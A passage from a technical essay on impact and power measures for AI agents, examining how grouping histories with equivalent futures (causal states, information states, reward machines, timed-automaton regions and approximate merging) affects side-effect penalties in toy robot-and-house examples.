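Naiff and Goel are more hopeful. They argue that people with opposite values can agree that invading a country has a large impact, even if they disagree about whether it is good. The features can also be rough proxies for what people value. Few people care about the moon for its own sake, but its disappearance would probably mean that something they do care about had changed. If the measure has to err, it can err towards treating too much as impactful, which makes the AI less useful but not more dangerous.

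These are good reasons to think that choosing a target takes less knowledge than specifying everything people want, but the advantage shrinks as more people have to be considered. Naiff and Goel suggest treating an act as impactful if it is impactful to anyone. That is a sensible precaution with two people, but in a whole city almost anything a robot does will matter to somebody, so the robot may have to do nothing.

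## Grouping histories that have the same future

To leave variables out of the target, somebody has to decide which ones matter. Another repair uses the environment's behaviour instead: the modeller keeps the full history but treats two histories as the same state if every future course of action has the same consequences after both. Differences in an inert log should then no longer create separate states, and nobody has to label the log irrelevant.

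### Folding the tree

Let h and h′ be two histories of actions and observations. They are equivalent if, for every sequence of future actions,

P(future observations | h, future actions) = P(future observations | h′, future actions)

Each set of equivalent histories becomes one state. If the same action and the same observation follow two equivalent histories, the longer histories are equivalent too, so the new states have the Markov property.

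In the three-room house with an action log, suppose the robot starts in the hall and observes only which room it is in. The histories "left, left, left" and "left, right, left" both end in the kitchen. Any further actions take the robot through the same rooms after either one, so the two histories merge, as do all others that end in the kitchen. Histories that end in the hall form a separate group, because going right leads to the hall from the kitchen but to the cellar from the hall. Histories that end in the cellar form a third group, because no action leads out of the cellar. Merging the histories turns the tree back into the original graph, and R(kitchen; hall) is γ again.

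How far it folds depends on what the robot observes. There are 2,047 logs of up to ten moves, and they form these groups:

| What the robot observes | Histories merge if they share | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Room | The room | 3 |
| Room and latest action | The room | 3 |
| Room and last two actions | The room and the latest action | 5 |
| Room and step number | The room and the number of steps | 30 |
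| Room and full log | Nothing merges | 2,047 |

Displaying the latest action doesn't stop histories from merging, because what the display shows next depends only on what the robot does next. In an option count, by contrast, adding the latest action to the state was enough to make the hub tie with the off state. A display of the last two actions keeps some histories separate, because it still shows one old action after the next move. If the robot sees the full log, every later observation shows the whole past, so no two histories merge. We therefore have to choose which observations count before using the method. The dispute over action logs was also about this choice.

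Grouping can also merge states that the plain model counts separately. If the corridor's ten states all look alike, the robot will see the same thing forever from any of them, so they merge and the corridor's option count falls from 10 to 1. This corrects the plain model's overcounting of the corridor's options, but only if the corridor has no numbers on its walls.

### Real deadlines stay in the state

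In the earlier example, the door between the hall and the kitchen stops working from step 5 onwards. The robot can start in any room, and there is no time limit. A robot in the kitchen at step 3 can still go to the hall and return, while a robot in the kitchen at step 5 is stuck. These histories have different futures, so they belong in different groups. From step 5 onwards the exact time no longer matters, and in the cellar it never matters. The infinitely many timed states therefore reduce to 13 groups: six for the kitchen (one for each step from 0 to 4, and one for all later steps), six for the hall and one for the cellar.

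This is the right model for prediction, but it doesn't fix every measure. If the robot starts in the kitchen and walks to the hall and back, it has two fewer steps before the door locks. It can't return to its starting state, so the unreachability measure still gives a penalty of 1. The robot has lost those two steps, but a designer who cares only about which room it is in still has to define the target as a set of states.

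### Causal states

The equivalence comes from computational mechanics, the study of how much structure a process has, where researchers call the groups causal states. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (Barnett and Crutchfield, 2014) extends the idea to processes with inputs. The formula above comes from that paper, with the agent's actions as the inputs.

To measure power, the formula has to hold future actions fixed, because power is about what the agent could do. Suppose the modeller instead compared what the robot would see if it followed its usual habits, and this robot always goes left. Starting in either the kitchen or the hall, it would then see the kitchen forever, so the two rooms would merge and the model would lose the fact that only one of them is next to the cellar.

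*Computational Mechanics* describes one way to find the groups, by first grouping histories that give the same prediction for the next observation and then looking further ahead. Suppose the house also has an attic beyond the kitchen, and the robot notices only whether it is in the cellar. Looking one step ahead, the attic and the kitchen seem the same because neither is next to the cellar. Looking two steps ahead separates them, because the robot can reach the cellar in two moves from the kitchen but not from the attic.

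A few causal states can replace a history of any length. In one of Barnett and Crutchfield's examples, an agent sends a 0 or a 1 through a channel at each step and gets a bit back. The channel returns the agent's next bit unchanged if the agent has sent an even number of 1s since its last 0, and returns a random bit if the number is odd. The agent therefore only needs to remember whether the number is even or odd. No fixed window of recent steps is always enough to work this out, because a long run of 1s sent and 1s returned fits both cases.

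Most of this theory assumes that a process's behavior doesn't depend on the time. Barnett and Crutchfield consider only stationary processes, and *Inferring Kernel ε-Machines* (2024) assumes that a given past leads to the same distribution of futures whenever it occurs. To model a door that locks at step 5 in that setting, the observations must include a timer. The timer is unnecessary if histories are finite and begin at step 0, because the length of a history gives the time.

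### Information states

The corresponding idea in reinforcement learning is an information state. Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, require two things of a summary Zₜ of the history:

- Together with the next action, Zₜ gives the same expected reward as the full history would.
- Together with the next action, Zₜ gives the same probabilities for Zₜ₊₁ as the full history would.

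An agent that uses only this summary can do as well as one that remembers everything. The full history is always a valid summary, but using it saves no memory.

An information state doesn't have to predict observations. In an example from Subramanian and colleagues, the state has two parts that develop independently once the agent has chosen its action, and the reward depends on only one of them. That part is an information state by itself, even if the agent sees both. If the other part is an action log, the information state can leave it out even when the robot can always see the log.

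Grouping histories that have the same future can remove an inert log from the state, but it can also remove the vase. In Krakovna and colleagues' two-vase world, a broken vase, like the log, influences nothing else. If the reward doesn't mention vases, an information state can merge "broken" with "intact", and a side-effect penalty on the merged states would miss the damage. If the information state must also predict everything the robot sees, it keeps the vase, but it also keeps a log the robot can see. Although people care about vases, neither condition can keep the vase and drop the log, because the two variables play the same part in the environment.

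For a measure over many goals, the summary has to give the right expected reward for each goal. If the goals concern only rooms, the summary can still omit the log. If they include an IID reward over logs, the summary has to distinguish every log. If the only reward is a constant, the entire world can be grouped into one state.

Dropping too much information from the history can reduce the reward an agent earns. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024) describes an endless row of numbered cells. In each cell, one of two actions gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent one cell to the right, while the other gives −1 and sends it back to the start. The agent sees only one of two colours, not the cell's number, and the colour isn't enough to determine the right action. With γ = 0.9, the best fixed rule from colours to actions earns about 4.0, because the agent keeps repeating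 a cycle of two right actions and a wrong one. With a clock it earns 10, so the clock belongs in this agent's state: an agent that has never chosen wrongly can work out its cell from the step number.

### Learning the map from histories to states

These definitions require knowing the environment's probabilities. In *Feature Reinforcement Learning*, Hutter (2009) asks how an agent could find a good grouping from experience alone, when no full history ever repeats. He looks for a map from histories to states that produces a sequence of states and rewards with a short code, counting the bits needed to describe the model as well as the data. The sequence always includes the rewards because the agent aims to collect them.

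Hutter recognized that relevance depends on the task. Small details in a camera image don't matter for driving a car, but they do for checking whether a painting is a copy. A map that kept every detail that might matter for some task would barely compress the history. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the trade-off between merging too many histories, which may make the best policy impossible to express, and merging too few, which slows learning.

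A bad merger can even reverse a decision. In Hutter's 2014 paper, an agent that cares only about its next reward has two states and two actions:

| | Reward in state 0 | Reward in state 1 | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action α | 1/6 | 1 | Always state 0 |
| Action β | 0 | 1/2 | Either state, equally likely |

Merging two states can lead to the wrong action even when the same action is best in both. Here α is better in both states, but an agent that always chooses α spends its time in state 0 and averages 1/6, while an agent that always chooses β spends half its time in each state and averages 1/4. A model that merges the states and learns from these averages therefore ranks β higher. Hutter's theorem allows two histories to be merged if they have the same value as well as the same best action.

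### Reward machines

A reward machine is a small automaton that keeps only the part of the past on which the reward depends. In *Expediting Reinforcement Learning by Incorporating Knowledge About Temporal Causality in the Environment*, Corazza, Partovi Aria and colleagues (2024) give the example of a robot that has to bring coffee or soda to an office. Soda and good coffee each earn 1, but 10% of the time the coffee machine produces bad coffee, which earns 0.1. The reward machine has five states: nothing collected yet, good coffee, bad coffee, soda, and finished. However long the robot wanders, its full state is its position on the grid and one of these five reward machine states.

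Knowing the building's layout allows more histories to be merged. In this grid, the soda is behind a one-way door, and the only route from there to the office goes past a flower pot that the robot must not touch. Corazza and colleagues combine such facts with the reward machine to compute the best and worst total reward still possible from each stage. If both are 0, nothing the robot does can change its reward, so they end the episode there. This treats a robot that has picked up the soda the same as one that has already finished, which is fair because neither has any power left over this reward.

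A state can sometimes record the stage of a task instead of the time. Krishnan and colleagues describe a car that is parking but can't observe its own speed. It may need to act differently at almost the same spot, depending on whether it is pulling up or backing in. Adding one flag that records whether the first stage has ended removes the need for a time-dependent policy.

### Clocks in program verification

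Engineers who verify real-time systems have included clocks in the state since the 1990s. Their standard model is the timed automaton, a finite automaton with clocks that all run at the same speed. A transition can require a clock to be at most 5, for example, and can reset clocks to zero. *Reachability in timed automata* (Srivathsan, 2022) defines a configuration as a node together with the reading of every clock. Readings are real numbers, so even a tiny system has infinitely many configurations.

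Most differences between clock readings don't matter, however. Suppose there is one clock and every condition compares it with a whole number up to 5. Then only 12 classes of reading matter: the six whole numbers from 0 to 5, the five gaps between them, and everything above 5. With several clocks, the classes also depend on which clock will reach its next whole number first. Verification researchers call these classes regions, and their number grows quickly but stays finite. The house with the locking door is a simple case because all steps from 5 onwards form one class.

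Modern tools usually work with larger sets of readings called zones, and there can be infinitely many of them. In one of Srivathsan's examples, action a can happen only when clock x reads 1, and it resets x. Action b can happen only when clock y reads 1, and nothing resets y. After n uses of a, y is ahead of x by n, so each use creates a new zone. But after the second use, b can no longer happen, and later zones differ only in how far y is ahead of x, which no longer affects what the automaton can do.

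A tool can stop exploring from one zone if everything that could happen from there could also happen from another zone at the same node. This one-way test is called simulation, and it is enough for finding every node the automaton can reach from the start. It isn't safe for measuring power, because a zone in which b has become impossible passes the test against the starting zone, in which b is still possible. Merging the two would hide the loss of b, which a measure of power should detect. Zones should be merged for measuring power only if the test holds in both directions.

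Kang, Lee and Kim (2000), in *An Efficient State Space Generation for the Analysis of Real-Time Systems*, begin with full histories instead of clock readings. Each state is a node and a list of all transitions so far with their times. They then merge in two steps:

1. History equivalence merges states whose lists contain the same transitions in the same order, whatever the times. This removes the explosion caused by time values, but the lists can still grow forever.
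2. Transition bisimulation merges states with the same future. Two states match if every transition available in one is available in the other and again leads to matching states. This leaves finitely many.

Their example is a railway crossing, where a controller signals the gate to come down exactly 100 seconds after a train approaches. In one history the controller has just sent this signal after two transitions, and in another it has just sent it for the second time, after ten. Both histories end at the same node with the same clock readings, so they merge, and the record of the earlier train is lost.

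The result preserves which nodes the system can reach and in what order events can happen. It doesn't preserve how much an agent can still do at a given time, because history equivalence discards times before comparing futures. Suppose a robot has to deliver a parcel by step 5. Picking it up at step 1 and picking it up at step 5 give the same untimed history, although regions would distinguish them. The merged state allows an on-time delivery because one is possible after the early pickup, so it overstates what the robot can do after the late one.

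### Recovering value instead of returning to a state

Another approach gives up on returning to any state and asks whether the agent can get back the value it has lost. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) use a condition of this kind in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, where an environment can depend on the whole history. They call an environment recoverable if

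max over policies π of |E under π* of V*(hₜ) − E under π of V*(hₜ)| → 0 as t grows

Here hₜ is the history at time t, π* is the optimal policy, and V* is the best value achievable from then on, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The condition compares an agent that has always behaved optimally with one that has behaved as badly as possible and only now starts to behave optimally.

Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for each step it spends in the kitchen, and γ = 0.9. The scaled value is 1 in the kitchen, 0.9 in the hall and 0 in the cellar. If the cellar is closed off, the worst past behaviour reduces the robot's value by 0.1, the loss from a one-step delay. If the cellar is open, it can reduce the value by 1. With a fixed γ, the 0.1 gap never shrinks to 0, so the limit requires an agent that looks further and further ahead as time passes. The loss from a one-step delay then shrinks toward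 0, while the loss from being in the cellar remains 1.

Adding a clock or a log changes none of these numbers as long as the reward ignores it, so testing whether an agent can recover value is much safer than testing whether it can return to a state. But the test covers only one reward. A robot that breaks a vase on its way to the kitchen has nothing to recover if its reward depends only on the kitchen. Testing many rewards would detect the broken vase, but the result would then depend on which rewards are chosen, as it does with attainable utility. If one of them gives 1 per step forever only when the first action was "left", a robot that began by going right can never recover that value.

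### Merging histories that are almost equivalent

In practice, two histories rarely have exactly the same future. Subramanian and colleagues therefore allow a summary to be slightly wrong about the expected reward and about its own next value, and they prove a bound on how much value the agent loses as a result. *Anticipating Oblivious Opponents in Stochastic Games* (2024) uses this result to replace unbounded histories with a finite machine that approximately tracks the agent's beliefs. *AURA* (2026) applies the existing theorem to a robot that updates a fixed-size memory as it acts, and contributes a way to train the memory to be useful for choosing actions and a measurement of the resulting bound.

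Hutter's 2014 paper takes approximation furthest. He groups histories by the optimal value of each action, rounded to a grid. If the agent may lose at most ε′ in value and has |A| actions, the number of groups needed in any environment at all is at most

(3 / (ε′(1 − γ)³))^|A|

For γ = 0.9, ε′ = 0.1 and two actions, the bound is 900 million states. It doesn't grow with the length of the history. Halving the permitted loss makes it four times as large, so the number of states depends on the modeller's tolerance as well as on the world.

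That is fine for choosing actions, because a small error in the summary causes only a small loss of reward. But a small error can greatly change the number of reachable states. Suppose the door between the hall and the kitchen rusts, so that an attempt to use it at step k fails with probability k/1000. The clock now has a small effect on what happens next. If we group only histories with exactly the same future, a robot starting in the hall at step 0 can reach 21 distinct states within ten steps: ten for the kitchen, ten for the hall and one for the cellar, where rust makes no difference.

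If the modeller rounds the failure probability down to the nearest 0.1, the count falls to 3. For a robot in the hall at step 95, the count is 5, because the door's failure probability reaches 10% during the next ten steps and the kitchen and the hall each count twice. The older robot therefore appears to have more options, even though its door is slightly more likely to fail. Reversibility penalties jump in the same way. With the starting state as the baseline, the rounded model gives a robot that waits in the hall a penalty of 0 for the first 99 steps and a penalty of 1 from step 100.
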